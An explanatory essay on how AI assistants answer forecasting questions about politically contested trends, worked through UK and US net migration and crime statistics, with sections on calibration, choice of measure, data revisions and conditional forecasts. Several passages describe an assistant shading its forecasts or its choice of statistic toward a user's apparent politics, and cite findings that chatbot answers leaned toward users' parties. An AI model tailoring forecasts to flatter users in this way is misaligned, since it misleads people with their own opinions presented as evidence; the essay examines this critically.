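# How an AI assistant should answer forecasting questions on politically contested trends

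## What the question asks of an assistant

A politically contested trend is a measurable quantity, such as net migration or the murder rate, whose direction political camps dispute or use against each other. People now ask AI assistants (chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) where these trends are heading. The assistant has to forecast a number from the evidence, and the person asking may care a lot which way it goes.

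Two people might ask the same assistant on the same day, "Will UK net migration be higher next year than this year, and by how much?" One adds that Labour has lost control of the borders, and the other that visa cuts are starving hospitals and universities of people. The first sounds conservative and the second progressive, but they have asked the same question.

Net migration is the number of people who move to a country for 12 months or more, minus the number who leave it for 12 months or more. The Office for National Statistics' *Long-term international migration, provisional* (26 November 2026) puts the UK figure at 77,000 for the year to June 2026, down from 204,000 a year earlier. "Next year" can then mean the year to June 2027. The 77,000 is a small difference between two large flows. Xinhua's *Britain's net migration falls to lowest level since 1997, excluding pandemic period* (2026)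 gives these as 738,000 arrivals and 661,000 departures. If arrivals rose by 5% and departures stayed the same, net migration would rise by almost half. The 77,000 may also be revised before next year's figure is published, because the Office for National Statistics lacked updated data on British nationals and had to project their movements over 15 months, longer than usual.

### The terms, on one example

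Suppose an assistant has weighed the evidence and arrived at a bell-shaped spread of possibilities for the year to June 2027, centred on 100,000 with a standard deviation of 70,000. (The numbers are pure invention, to give the definitions something to hold on to.)

A *point estimate* is a single number given as the forecast, in this case 100,000, or 23,000 more than this year. A *predictive distribution* gives a probability for each possible value. This one assigns an 80% chance to a figure between about 10,000 and 190,000, a 63% chance to a figure above this year's 77,000, and about an 8% chance to a negative figure, meaning that more people leave than arrive. The user asked whether the number will be higher, so the assistant should answer with a probability, which the point estimate alone cannot provide.

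An assistant is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. Of the events it gives a 63% chance, about 63% happen. If it gives a 63% chance that net migration will rise, a fall would not show that the estimate was wrong.

*Neutrality* is more ambiguous. It can mean that the assistant weighs the evidence in the same way whichever side the result helps, or that the result helps neither side. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026). That could mean either. Even a forecast made by a neutral method can hardly avoid helping one side when the quantity must go up or down and politicians have already made claims about the direction, so the word is best kept for the method. In the example, both users hear 100,000 because the evidence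 supports that figure, even if one of them dislikes it.

*Sycophancy* is shifting an answer towards what the user seems to believe or want, beyond what the evidence warrants. An assistant that tells the first user 160,000 and the second 40,000, based only on their politics, is being sycophantic. An *identity cue*, which can trigger such a shift, is anything in a prompt, conversation or stored memory that signals the user's politics or social group, such as the remarks about the borders and the hospitals. Cues can also come from earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can draw on. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), found that answers to election questions leaned slightly towards the user's own party when this memory was on.

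### The number and the quarrel around it

What the figure will be is an empirical question, and we can check the forecast once statisticians publish the number. Whether 100,000 people is too many, too few or about right is a question of value that visa data can't settle, so two people who agree on the forecast can still want opposite policies.

Questions about blame and credit are partly factual and partly matters of judgement. "Who is responsible for the fall?" combines a question about causes, which evidence can in principle answer, with a judgement about who deserves praise. Politicians tend to make both kinds of claim at once. When the net migration figure of 77,000 came out, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said, "This government has restored control." Inquisitr's *ONS puts UK net migration at 77,000, less than half previous figure* (2026) also quotes her claim that the government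 had brought the figure down 92 per cent from its peak under its predecessor. The 77,000 is a count, and the 92 per cent is arithmetic on two counts. The claim that this government caused the fall is disputable, since The Irish Times' *UK net migration falls to lowest level since 1997, excluding pandemic* (2026) credits policies of both Labour and Conservative governments. "Control" is a word of praise. An assistant could confirm the two figures and still have good reason not to endorse the causal claim or the praise.

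It helps to distinguish between predicting the number, which the assistant can do, and the political argument, which it can leave to people. But the number still attracts political pressure because people use it to judge political success. The Migration Observatory at the University of Oxford pointed out, as Inquisitr reports, that net migration has now reached the "tens of thousands", a government target that went unmet throughout the 2010s. That target makes 100,000 a political threshold. Forecasts of 95,000 and 105,000 are statistically almost the same (they differ by a seventh of a standard deviation on the invented distribution), but only the lower one implies that the old target is still met.

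A forecast is also easier to argue over than a published figure. Once statisticians release their estimate, a politician who dislikes it has to dispute the data. For the year or so before that, there is nothing to check the forecast against, so a user can dismiss an unwelcome number as the bias of whoever produced it.

Citing official statistics may not calm a dispute either, because trust in the source can be partisan. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with high trust in federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while among Democrats it fell from 72% to 41%. The presidency changed parties in between. Only 15% of Americans trust what the federal government tells them about immigration, down from 20% two years earlier. Britain may differ, and general trust in agencies is not the same as trust in one statistical series. Still, an assistant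 that cites the government's own figures should expect some users to distrust them because of their source.

### How the demands collide

Suppose the assistant gives both users the same calibrated reply: a 63% chance of a rise, with 100,000 as the central figure and a wide range around it. To a Labour loyalist, this can sound like a prediction that the statistic the government is proudest of is about to get worse. The user who thinks the borders are out of control may find a rise of 23,000 suspiciously small. Calibration is a property of many forecasts, so neither user can see it in a single one, and they judge the reply by its direction instead.

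An assistant should not change a 63% forecast to 50% to avoid appearing to take sides. A forecast of 50% means that two outcomes are equally likely, which is different from treating two parties equally. If an assistant answered 50% on a hundred questions where the evidence supported 63%, about 63 of the events would happen, and its forecasts would be consistently too low.

If the assistant instead declines to commit itself, replying only that migration depends on policy, the economy and events abroad and that experts disagree, its answer carries no information. Those statements were true when net migration was at its peak and will be true next year whatever the figure is, so no result could count against them. The answer doesn't help a university estimate its overseas enrolment or a council plan school places. It also isn't especially neutral in effect, since each user keeps the expectation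 they brought.

A wide range differs from a vague answer because it can turn out to be wrong, though the two may look alike in a chat window. "Probably between 10,000 and 190,000" commits the assistant to quite a lot. Mahmood's 92 per cent figure implies a past peak above 900,000, so a user who expects an immediate return to that level can see that the assistant thinks it very unlikely.

The most comfortable answer is the one that agrees with the user. An assistant could tell the first user that net migration will rebound to about 160,000 and the second that it will sink to about 40,000. Both figures are within the range the evidence allows, and the assistant can support each with respectable arithmetic. Net migration would be roughly 160,000 if departures dropped by an eighth and arrivals held steady, and roughly 40,000 if arrivals dropped by another 5% and departures held steady. The lower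 forecast fits the recent trend, as the Office for National Statistics found that arrivals from outside the EU fell by 45,000 for work and by 33,000 for study over the year. The same bulletin also offers support for the higher forecast, because net migration from outside the EU is still running at 258,000. The assistant would tell neither user anything false about the present, and neither would see the other's answer.

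But the two forecasts are 120,000 apart, so at least one of them will miss the published figure by 60,000 or more, which is most of this year's total. Even the user with the closer forecast will have mistaken their own opinion, repeated back to them, for independent evidence. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University who studies the effects of AI on society, described the result for voters who consult chatbots: "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." Tech Times UK also quotes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who had spent hours going over a ballot with ChatGPT and concluded that it was "kind of a people pleaser".

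It is also hard to know which forecast would please a user. Someone who complains about the borders may want to hear that migration will fall, because they would like less of it, or that it will rise, because that would prove the government has failed. People's hopes and expectations can conflict, and an assistant cannot tell from a single remark which of them the user would like confirmed. If it tailors its number anyway, it has to rely on a stereotype of what conservatives or progressives like to hear.

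### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The survey figures range from under a tenth of American adults to more than four in ten, and most of that spread probably comes from differences in the questions. The Center for Information Technology Policy likewise finds that the share of American adults who have used AI to get information about elections ranges from 8% to 40%, depending on which question they are asked.

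The 8% figure comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, but the Princeton post links to the wrong Pew publication. It links to *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, which draws on a February survey about chatbot use in general. In that survey, about half of adults used chatbots, about four in ten used them to search for information, and 13% used them to get news. The election figure comes from a later survey, which Van Green reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, and 8% said they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. This is a narrow measure because it covers only current use for one set of elections, and it is a share of all adults, including the half who don't use chatbots. According to Fingerlakes1.com's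 *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), the share is 15% among chatbot users, and 11% among all adults under 50 compared with 4% among older adults.

The 40% comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, two American civic organisations. The Princeton post does not give the wording of their question, so the cause of the gap is partly guesswork. A question about whether someone has *ever* used AI in this way would catch everybody who tried it once, and a question about "AI" could take in more than chatbots. (A different 40% sits inside Pew's October survey and is easy to mistake for this one. It is the share of election-information users who wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, which works out at about 3% of all adults.)

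Other polls suggest that wording can change the figure that much. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in April, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Up to 44% therefore do so at least occasionally, which is close to the top of the Princeton range, though the question was about politics in general and not an election. Polls of voters fall in between. Tech Times UK reports that about one in five voters told the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in September that they consult chatbots for election news and voting. The newsletter caucusai, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, reports that 15% intend to seek information from chatbots for the autumn vote.

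The broad wording is the better guide for a question about net migration. An American who asked a chatbot in spring where immigration was heading would count in Verasight's 44% but could truthfully answer no to Pew's question in October. None of these polls covers Britain or reports forecasting questions separately. They also miss people who never open a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and someone who types the migration question into a search box may get a machine-written forecast without asking for one.

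## Deciding which measure the forecast is about

People often ask whether immigration is going up or crime is getting worse, but these questions are too vague for any published figure to settle. Before forecasting, an assistant has to specify the quantity, population, period, source, and data release, so that someone can later check whether the forecast was right.

The question "Is immigration to Britain going up?" could be about the number of people who arrive or about net migration, and it could cover everyone or only foreign nationals. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) net migration figure of 77,000 covers all nationalities, including a net loss of 137,000 British nationals. For foreign nationals alone, the figure is a little over 210,000.

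The period can trip up even a careful assistant. Ferguson (2026), in *UK net migration set to fall to lowest level since 1997*, reports that the Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official fiscal forecaster, expects net migration of 120,000 in 2026. Next to the 77,000, that looks like a forecast of a rise. But the 120,000 is for the calendar year, and the forecaster was predicting a fall from 171,000 in calendar 2025. The 77,000 runs from July 2025 to June 2026, so the two periods share only six months. (How accurate such official projections are is a separate matter, which belongs with making the estimate.)

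### What the migration figures count

Gross immigration counts only arrivals. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, reports in *Net migration falls to lowest level since 1997, excluding pandemic* that arrivals fell 17% over the year, from 893,000 to 738,000. Departures also fell, from 689,000 to 661,000. If departures had fallen by the same number as arrivals, net migration would not have changed.

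Visa figures count permissions granted. The ONS explained in its May 2026 bulletin that they are always higher than the immigration estimate because some people never use their visa and others leave within a year.

Asylum claims are requests for protection as a refugee, from people who came on a visa as well as people who crossed the Channel in small boats. If someone studies in Britain for a year and then claims asylum, the Home Office (the interior ministry) counts them as an asylum claimant, but the ONS still counts them as a student migrant in its net migration figures, to avoid counting them twice.

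Americans argue more about border encounters, which are occasions when officials stop or process someone at the border. Encounters don't measure how many people immigration adds to the population, because they include people who are immediately removed and miss those who cross unseen. In *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026*, Edelberg, Veuger and Watson (2026) had to infer unseen entries from encounters, using the ratio between the two in earlier years. They estimated 22,000 to 39,000 unseen entries in 2025, down from about 270,000 in 2024.

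These measures often move together, but not always. In November 2025, Smith and Sandford's *Sharp fall in UK net migration with drop in arrivals* reported that net migration had fallen by two-thirds, to 204,000, while asylum claims had reached a record. A chatbot asked that week whether immigration was falling could have said yes or no and cited an official figure for either answer. A year later, EconoTimes' *UK Net Migration Falls to Provisional 77,000* (2026) reported that both had fallen, asylum claims by 33%.

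### Which release counts

The ONS has published at least four figures for UK net migration in calendar 2022. The Migration Observatory's *UK migration data revised upwards yet again* lists them: 606,000 in May 2023, 745,000 in November 2023, 764,000 in May 2024 and 873,000 in November 2024. A forecast made in 2022 that the year's figure would exceed 700,000 would have been wrong in May 2023 and right six months later, only because the ONS had revised its estimate.

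Early estimates change because the ONS has to assume how many recent arrivals will stay. Only stays of 12 months or more count, and many of these people have not been in the country that long when the ONS publishes its first figure. It corrects the assumption when the travel records come in. The ONS also changes its methods. When it raised its estimate for the year to June 2023 by 166,000, it cited fuller data, better information on Ukraine visas and an improved way of estimating migration from outside the EU.

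A change of data source can matter as much. In November 2025 the ONS began estimating the migration of British nationals from government records, such as tax and benefits, instead of a passenger survey. EIN reported that the switch changed their estimated net migration for 2024 from minus 17,000 to minus 114,000. That difference of 97,000 is larger than the latest net migration figure.

Revisions can also be reversed. The ONS first estimated net migration for the year to June 2025 at 204,000. In May 2026 it raised this to 219,000 because, as UnHerd (2026) explained, it had overestimated how many people on family visas had left. In November it went back to 204,000. Between those two revisions, the fall to the 171,000 reported for calendar 2025 was 33,000 using the old figure or 48,000 using the new one. The ONS tells users not to add its latest estimates to a series from an earlier release,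 but an assistant that assembles its answer from several web pages can easily make this mistake.

In May 2026 the ONS gave a 95% interval of 145,000 to 197,000 around its estimate of 171,000, and warned that the interval probably understated the uncertainty because it left out errors in the underlying records. For the November release, the ONS switched to intervals based mainly on how far it had revised past estimates. These are more useful to a forecaster because they show how much the figure may change after the question seems to have closed.

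### One American year, several answers

Sources disagree on whether US net migration in 2025 was positive or negative. The U.S. Census Bureau put it at 1.3 million in *New Population Estimates Show Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes projections for Congress, put it at about 400,000. Edelberg and her co-authors, economists at the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute, thought more people had left than arrived.

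| Estimate | Period | Net migration |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | year to July 2025 | +1.3 million |
| CBO | calendar 2025 | about +400,000 |
| Edelberg and colleagues, January 2026 | calendar 2025 | −295,000 to −10,000 |
| The same economists, December 2026 | calendar 2025 | −260,000 to −70,000 |
| U.S. Census Bureau, projection | year to July 2026 | +321,000 |
| The same economists, December 2026 | calendar 2026 | −890,000 to −340,000 |

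The two official figures differ mostly because they cover different periods. The Census Bureau's year begins in July, so its figure for 2025 includes the second half of 2024, when far more people were arriving. The economist Jed Kolko, in *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates*, notes that the bureau's 1.3 million lies between the CBO's figures for calendar 2024 (2.3 million) and calendar 2025 (408,000). The average of those two CBO figures is about 1.35 million, so the two agencies nearly agree.

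The CBO and the economists both cover calendar 2025, so different dates cannot explain the gap between their estimates. The economists count more deportations. They also assume that tougher enforcement leads more immigrants to leave voluntarily, whereas the CBO assumes that it leads fewer to leave. There are good arguments for both assumptions, since some people leave before they can be detained and others stay because they fear they could never return. The United States keeps no detailed count of departures, so there is little data to show which effect is larger. The economists put the extra voluntary departures at 210,000 to 405,000. If the larger number goes with their lower estimate, as it presumably does, removing these departures would make both ends of their range positive. Whether the United States is estimated to have gained or lost migrants in 2025 therefore depends largely on an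 assumption about behaviour that hardly anyone has measured.

Some much lower numbers deserve less weight. Analysts using the Current Population Survey, a monthly household survey, found that the foreign-born population had fallen by about 2 million, which implies net migration of minus 1.5 million or lower. But the survey's population totals for 2025 were projections made in late 2024. When respondents include fewer immigrants, the fixed total pushes up the estimate of US-born people, in this case by an implausible 2 million. The Department of Homeland Security then claimed that 2.5 million "illegal aliens" had left. Edelberg and colleagues think it reached this number by adding deportations to a survey-based decline that would already have included them.

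For 2026, the newest independent estimate is the economists' December update, AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026). Its midpoint for net migration is minus 615,000, more than 900,000 below the Census Bureau's projection. Part of the gap arises because the two figures cover periods half a year apart. The Census Bureau also made its projection in January, on the condition that current trends continued, and they did not. The economists' January range for 2026 had reached up to plus 185,000. *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time* (Brown, 2026) attributes the loss of the positive part of that range partly to tighter limits on legal immigration. The CBO explained in its *Demographic Outlook* (2026) that it, too, had cut its net immigration projections for 2025 to 2029 since January 2025, partly because of the administration's actions.

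A forecast about net migration in America should name its source and distinguish "falling" from "negative". The U.S. Census Bureau reported in *International Migration Remained Flat in the 10% of Counties* (2026) that net migration fell in every state between 2024 and 2025 but remained above zero in all of them.

### Crime has two standard measures

Police-recorded crime is the number of offences that police learn of and write down. A victim survey measures the crimes that a sample of people have experienced, whether or not they told anyone. In the United States, the FBI compiles the police figures and the Bureau of Justice Statistics runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, which covers people aged 12 and over. Victims report fewer than half of the survey's violent incidents to the police. The survey excludes murders, because it relies on interviews with victims, and crimes against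 businesses. Its headline violent crime rate also includes simple assault (an attack without a weapon or serious injury), which the FBI's violent crime total excludes.

In 2022 the FBI's figures and the victimisation survey moved in opposite directions. The FBI first reported that violent crime had fallen by 1.7%, while the survey's rate of violent victimisation rose from 16.5 to 23.5 per 1,000 people, an increase of more than 40%. Both sides therefore had real statistics to cite during the 2024 presidential campaign, when Democrats tended to use the FBI's figures and Republicans the survey's.

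The FBI later revised its figures, and the 1.7% fall became a rise of about 4.5%. The original comparison had an unreliable baseline because many police departments didn't send data for 2021, when the FBI changed its reporting system. The revised police figures and the survey now both show a rise for 2022, though they still differ on its size. A forecast that "violent crime will fall in 2022, according to the FBI" would have been right when the figures were first released but wrong after the revision.

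England and Wales also have both measures, but the police figures there have been misleading in the other direction. In 2014 inspectors estimated that police forces were failing to record about one in five crimes reported to them. Forces then tightened their recording. Recorded violence more than doubled over the following five years, but the ONS's Crime Survey for England and Wales found no comparable rise.

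The survey is usually the better measure of long-run trends in common crimes against individuals, because changes in police recording don't affect it. Police figures are better for murder, which is rare but seldom goes unrecorded, and for shoplifting, which a household survey misses. No measure of crime as a whole is as obviously standard as net migration is for migration, so an assistant has to use more judgment in choosing one.

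### True numbers that favour a side

The starting year can affect how a forecast sounds as much as the measure does. The invented central forecast of 100,000 for the year to June 2027 is a 30% rise on the latest year, a 51% fall on the year before that, and an 89% fall from the peak of 944,000 in the year to March 2023. An assistant that gave the 30% rise to the user who complained about the borders and the 89% fall to the other would leave them with different impressions of the same forecast.

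The home secretary's claim that Labour had cut net migration by 92 per cent, which Inquisitr quoted, also starts from that peak. Labour took office in July 2024, and the ONS's November 2025 figures show that net migration had already fallen to 649,000 in the year to June 2024. About a third of the fall therefore happened under the Conservatives, though this share is rough because it mixes figures from different releases. Measured from 649,000, the fall is 88 per cent, which is close to the home secretary's figure, but starting from the peak credits Labour with a fall of nearly 300,000 that came before it took office.

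Using the same economists' work, a supporter of the US administration can say that net migration has turned negative, and a critic can say that deportations barely rose, from around 285,000 in 2024 to 310,000 or 315,000 in 2025. Both claims can be true because net migration fell mainly because fewer people arrived. Gooding (2026) reports in *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* that arrivals dropped from about 4.7 million to 2.6 million in 2025, while total exits rose only from 2.5 million to between 2.6 and 2.8 million.

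An assistant can be sycophantic without misreporting any number. If it interprets "immigration" as asylum claims when the user sounds conservative and as net migration when the user sounds progressive, each forecast may be well calibrated for its own measure. Checking the forecasts against published data would never reveal that the choice of measure changed with the user's apparent politics.

### Ask, choose or report both

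Asking the user to clarify an ambiguous question works well when the answer depends on what they need. A university planning its enrolment wants study arrivals, and a council planning school places wants to know about families with children. Asking every time works badly, because many people who ask about immigration have no particular statistic in mind, and an answer would help them more than a question about whether they mean "long-term net flows". It also encourages users who know the statistics to pick the one that suits them.

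If the assistant uses the standard measure and says so, which takes only a clause, everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer, and users can see the choice and object to it. However, which measure is "standard" is sometimes a matter of opinion, and a default can itself be slanted. For example, an assistant that always used police-recorded crime would have wrongly reported an epidemic of violence in England and Wales after 2014.

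Reporting two measures avoids that problem when respectable sources disagree about the direction of a trend, as they did about American violent crime in 2022. But it makes the answer longer, and readers can accept the measure they like and ignore the other. The assistant also has to choose the second measure, which can reintroduce bias.

The most sensible rule is to use the standard measure by default, add a second if it shows the trend going the other way, and ask about the person's purpose only when it would change the choice of measure. A stated purpose is a good reason to switch measures, but a political remark isn't, because it hints at which answer the user might welcome and is weak evidence of which statistic they need.

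### The running question in exact form

Both users in the running example asked about net migration, so they have already settled the quantity. What remains is mostly the release, and there is a real choice to make about "this year". By the time the figure for the year to June 2027 comes out, the ONS may have revised the 77,000. If it had moved to 95,000 and the new figure were 90,000, net migration would have fallen on a like-for-like comparison but risen against the number the users know. The like-for-like comparison is the better description of the trend. The fixed threshold is better for a forecast, because everyone can see it now and the forecaster doesn't have to predict the revision of the old figure as well as the new one. The question therefore uses the fixed threshold:

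*Will the first official estimate of UK net migration for the year to June 2027 be higher than 77,000, and by how much?*

- **Quantity:** long-term net migration, as the ONS defines it.
- **Population:** all nationalities, including British citizens.
- **Period:** 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2027.
- **Source:** the ONS bulletin on long-term international migration for the year ending June 2027.
- **Release:** the first published estimate, to the nearest thousand, whatever method the ONS uses. Later revisions do not change the result, and a figure of exactly 77,000 counts as no rise.
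- **Resolution date:** the day of publication, probably in late November 2027. The Office for National Statistics published its June figures on 27 November in 2025 and on 26 November in 2026. The release due on 27 May 2027 should cover calendar 2026, so it does not settle the question.

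## Producing a calibrated estimate

On the evidence available in early December 2026, UK net migration will probably not be higher next year than this year. A reasonable forecast for the year to June 2027 has a median of 50,000, an 80% range from −40,000 to 140,000, and a 35% chance of exceeding 77,000. This forecast replaces the invented distribution centred on 100,000. Another careful forecaster could defend a 25% or 50% chance instead, because several steps in the estimate depend on judgement.

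### The base rate and the trend

A base rate is how often something happened, or its usual level, in comparable past cases. Forecasters start with it so that they don't give the latest news too much weight. Brindle (2026), in *How the UK’s net migration figure hit its target*, puts average net migration in the 2010s at around 250,000 a year and says it had stayed above 100,000 until now, except for a brief period in 2020. Someone who knew only this would think a rise from 77,000 almost certain.

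The 2010s may not be comparable with today, because EU citizens could move to Britain freely then and now need visas. A long-run average can also be far off when conditions change. *Forecasting net migration*, an article by the Office for Budget Responsibility, gives an average of about 240,000 a year for 2012 to 2019 and a figure of 891,000 for 2022. A forecast for 2022 based on that average would have been about 650,000 too low. Next year's level is usually closer to this year's than to the average of a decade ago, so a better starting point is to assume no change, which gives a forecast of 77,000 with even odds of a rise.

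The recent trend points lower. Net migration was 649,000 in the year to June 2024, 204,000 a year later and then 77,000. Another fall of 127,000 would take it to −50,000, and another fall of the same proportion would take it to 29,000, though neither extrapolation has much theory behind it.

The overlap between annual totals allows a slightly better guess. The year to June 2026 and calendar 2025, for which UnHerd reported 171,000, both include the second half of 2025. Replacing the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026 lowered the total by 94,000, although some of the drop may be revision, since the two figures come from different releases. Suppose half of the drop, 47,000, came after the end of 2025. Then even if migration held steady at its early-2026 level, the total for the year to June 2027 would be about 30,000, because it would no longer include the higher second half of 2025.

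A fall in departures could eventually raise net migration. Ball (2026), in *Net migration is over. Now what?*, cites Madeleine Sumption, director of the Migration Observatory, as saying that most immigrants either leave within about five years or stay for life. A surge in arrivals therefore produces a smaller surge in departures a few years later. Once the people who came around the 2023 peak have left or settled, departures should fall and net migration should recover. Ball reports a "widespread consensus" that net migration will keep falling through 2027, while Brindle warns that it may not stay this low. Both could be right, and for this question it only matters whether net migration starts to rise before June 2027.

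### What the official forecaster expects

The OBR forecasts arrivals for each type of visa from recent applications and grants. It then applies a stay rate, the share of each group still in Britain a given number of years after arrival. It assumes that nearly half of students have left after six years, compared with about 30% of workers, 15% of people on family and dependant visas, and 10% of those on humanitarian visas. British citizens and EU citizens with older residence rights don't need visas, so the OBR has to assume a net figure for them directly.

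Changes in these assumptions can cancel out. In autumn 2025 the OBR expected new rules to reduce work visas, but it also had evidence that recent migrants were staying longer than it had thought. Fewer arrivals and fewer departures left its net migration forecast unchanged.

In October 2026, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) put net migration at 120,000 for the year to mid-2026, rising gradually to 230,000 by the year to mid-2031. The 120,000 covers the same twelve months as the 77,000, not calendar 2026 as Ferguson thought, so the two figures can be compared directly.

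A steady rise from 120,000 to 230,000 would add 22,000 a year. Adding that to 120,000 gives 142,000 for the year to mid-2027. Adding it to 77,000, the figure the ONS has since published, gives 99,000. The second estimate is a better use of the projection because it keeps the OBR's projected direction but replaces a starting point now known to be wrong.

Even the direction of the trend is less certain than it looks. The OBR says the projected rise largely reflects its assumption that net emigration of British and EU citizens will fall. In March it forecast that the net outflow of British citizens would shrink to about 85,000 a year and that EU net migration would return to zero by 2028. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) now estimates net migration at −137,000 for British citizens and −45,000 for EU citizens. Closing both gaps would add 97,000, which is most of the projected rise of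 110,000. There is little sign of this happening yet. The British figure barely moved over the past year, and it is also the one the ONS is least sure of.

The October forecast also leaves out two policy changes. One is a change to the salary requirements for work visas, which the government confirmed after the OBR's deadline. The other is the home secretary's plan to make migrants wait ten years for permanent residence instead of five, and up to 15 if they came on health and social care visas. The OBR thought the details of this plan too uncertain to include. The plan would probably lower net migration by making Britain less attractive to come to or stay in, but a rule that took effect in spring 2027 would affect only the last few months of the period.

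### How far off such forecasts have been

The OBR's estimate of 120,000 was 43,000 too high, even though the year it covered had ended four months before publication. Its longer-term forecast has changed even more. O'Donnell (2026) reports in *Migration policy from Labour could hurt UK economic growth* that the OBR cut its average forecast for 2026 to 2030 from 295,000 a year to 235,000 between November 2025 and March 2026. In October it made a further cut of about 70,000 a year. The forecast for roughly the same period therefore fell by about 130,000 a year in eleven months.

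Some outside forecasters did better. Before the October forecast, Andrew Goodwin of the consultancy Oxford Economics said the OBR would have to cut its migration assumptions because migration was running well below them, according to Mortgage Introducer's *Lower immigration to hit UK growth and squeeze fiscal headroom, economists warn*. Ball cited a range by James Bowes of the University of Warwick, from about 50,000 to a little over 100,000 for the year to June 2026, and the published figure fell near the middle. One accurate range is too little to establish a track record, but it does suggest that following recent visa data closely improves forecasts a few months ahead.

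The best-known British forecasting error concerns the EU's 2004 enlargement. In *The impact of EU enlargement on migration flows* (2003), written for the Home Office, Dustmann and colleagues estimated that net migration from the new member states would be 5,000 to 13,000 a year. Hundreds of thousands of people came. The researchers had assumed that Germany would open its labour market too, but Germany kept it closed for years. Politicians still cite the number as proof that experts can't be trusted on immigration, usually without mentioning the assumption.

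Bijak and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing time series models for forecasting international migration*, tested statistical methods more systematically. They ran various models on past UK data, compared the forecasts with what followed, and checked whether the forecast ranges contained the outcome as often as they should. Migration flows were all hard to predict, some more than others, and no method was best for all of them. An assistant that reports a sophisticated model's forecast with a narrow range should therefore consider whether the range is too narrow.

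American forecasts have missed by more. In January 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected net immigration of 2 million for that year, and it now puts the figure at about 400,000. The projection assumed that existing laws and policies would continue, but a new administration took office the same month.

Crime has no routine official projection like the OBR's for migration, and its most famous forecast was wrong in direction as well as size. In the mid-1990s the political scientist John DiIulio and the criminologist James Alan Fox were among those who warned of a coming wave of youth violence in the United States, partly because the number of teenage boys was about to grow. DiIulio called the worst of them "super-predators". The number of boys did grow, but their rate of violent crime fell by much more. Both men later signed a brief to the Supreme Court acknowledging that the wave had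 never come. Murder rates can also change sharply without much warning. American murders rose by almost 30% in 2020 and fell by about 15% in 2024. The latest figure, with a wide range around it, is hard to beat as a forecast of next year's murder rate.

### From the evidence to a distribution

One way to turn a central forecast into a range is to assume that future forecast errors will be similar to past ones, as the OBR does for inflation. Its central forecast for 2027 is 3½%, with a one-in-five chance of more than 4½% and a similar chance of less than 2½%.

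There are too few years of migration data under the present visa system to do this formally, so the forecaster has to use judgement to set both the centre and the width of the distribution. The table gives the chance of a rise for four possible centres, assuming a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 70,000.

| Basis for the forecast | Centre | Chance of a figure above 77,000 |
|---|---|---|
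| The OBR's yearly rise, added to 77,000 | 99,000 | 62% |
| No change | 77,000 | 50% |
| Migration holds at its early-2026 level | 30,000 | 25% |
| Arrivals and departures balance | 0 | 14% |

The last row stands in for Ball's prediction that, from next year, more people will leave Britain than arrive. The four centres average about 52,000, which rounds to 50,000. Equal weights are crude, but none of the four has a long enough record to justify unequal ones.

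A standard deviation of 70,000 seems about right. It implies a typical miss of about 56,000, and a miss of more than 115,000 one time in ten. The OBR missed by 43,000 when the year was already over, and a forecast for a year with seven months still to run will probably miss by more. The last annual change was 127,000. The standard deviation also has to cover errors in the first official estimate as well as changes in migration itself.

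In a bell curve, 80% of the probability lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. Here that is 90,000 on either side of 50,000, or −40,000 to 140,000. The threshold of 77,000 is 0.39 standard deviations above the centre, so there is a 35% chance of exceeding it. There is a 24% chance of a negative figure. The answer to "and by how much?" is therefore a central estimate of a fall of 27,000, with an 80% range from a fall of 117,000 to a rise of 63,000.

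A bell curve gives too little probability to extreme outcomes. This one puts the chance of a figure above 300,000 at less than 1 in 5,000, which seems too low only four years after Britain began taking in Ukrainians fleeing the war. Assigning one or two percent to such surprises would barely change the other numbers.

### When the forecast depends on policy

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if something else happens. The OBR's projections are conditional on the government's stated policy at the time. They estimate net migration if policy stays as announced, so a user who wants to know what net migration will actually be also needs the chance that policy changes.

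The overall probability is a sum over the possible policies, with each term the chance of the policy multiplied by the chance of the outcome under it:

P(rise) = Σ P(policy) × P(rise given policy)

Suppose, for illustration, that everybody agrees the chance of a rise is 20% if the government soon applies the longer wait for permanent residence to migrants already in Britain, and 40% if it doesn't. Ferguson reports that housing secretary Angela Rayner and London mayor Sadiq Khan object to the plan, so people can reasonably disagree about what Labour will do.

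| Forecaster | Chance that the rule applies soon | Overall chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 80% | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% |
| Camp B | 10% | 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 40% = 38% |
| Assistant | 25% | 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 40% = 35% |

The camps agree completely about migration. Their estimates are 14 points apart because they disagree about the Labour Party, though they might accuse each other of not understanding migration. An assistant that gives only the 35% hides the source of the disagreement. If it adds the two conditional figures, each camp can put in its own view of the politics and see how much that changes the estimate.

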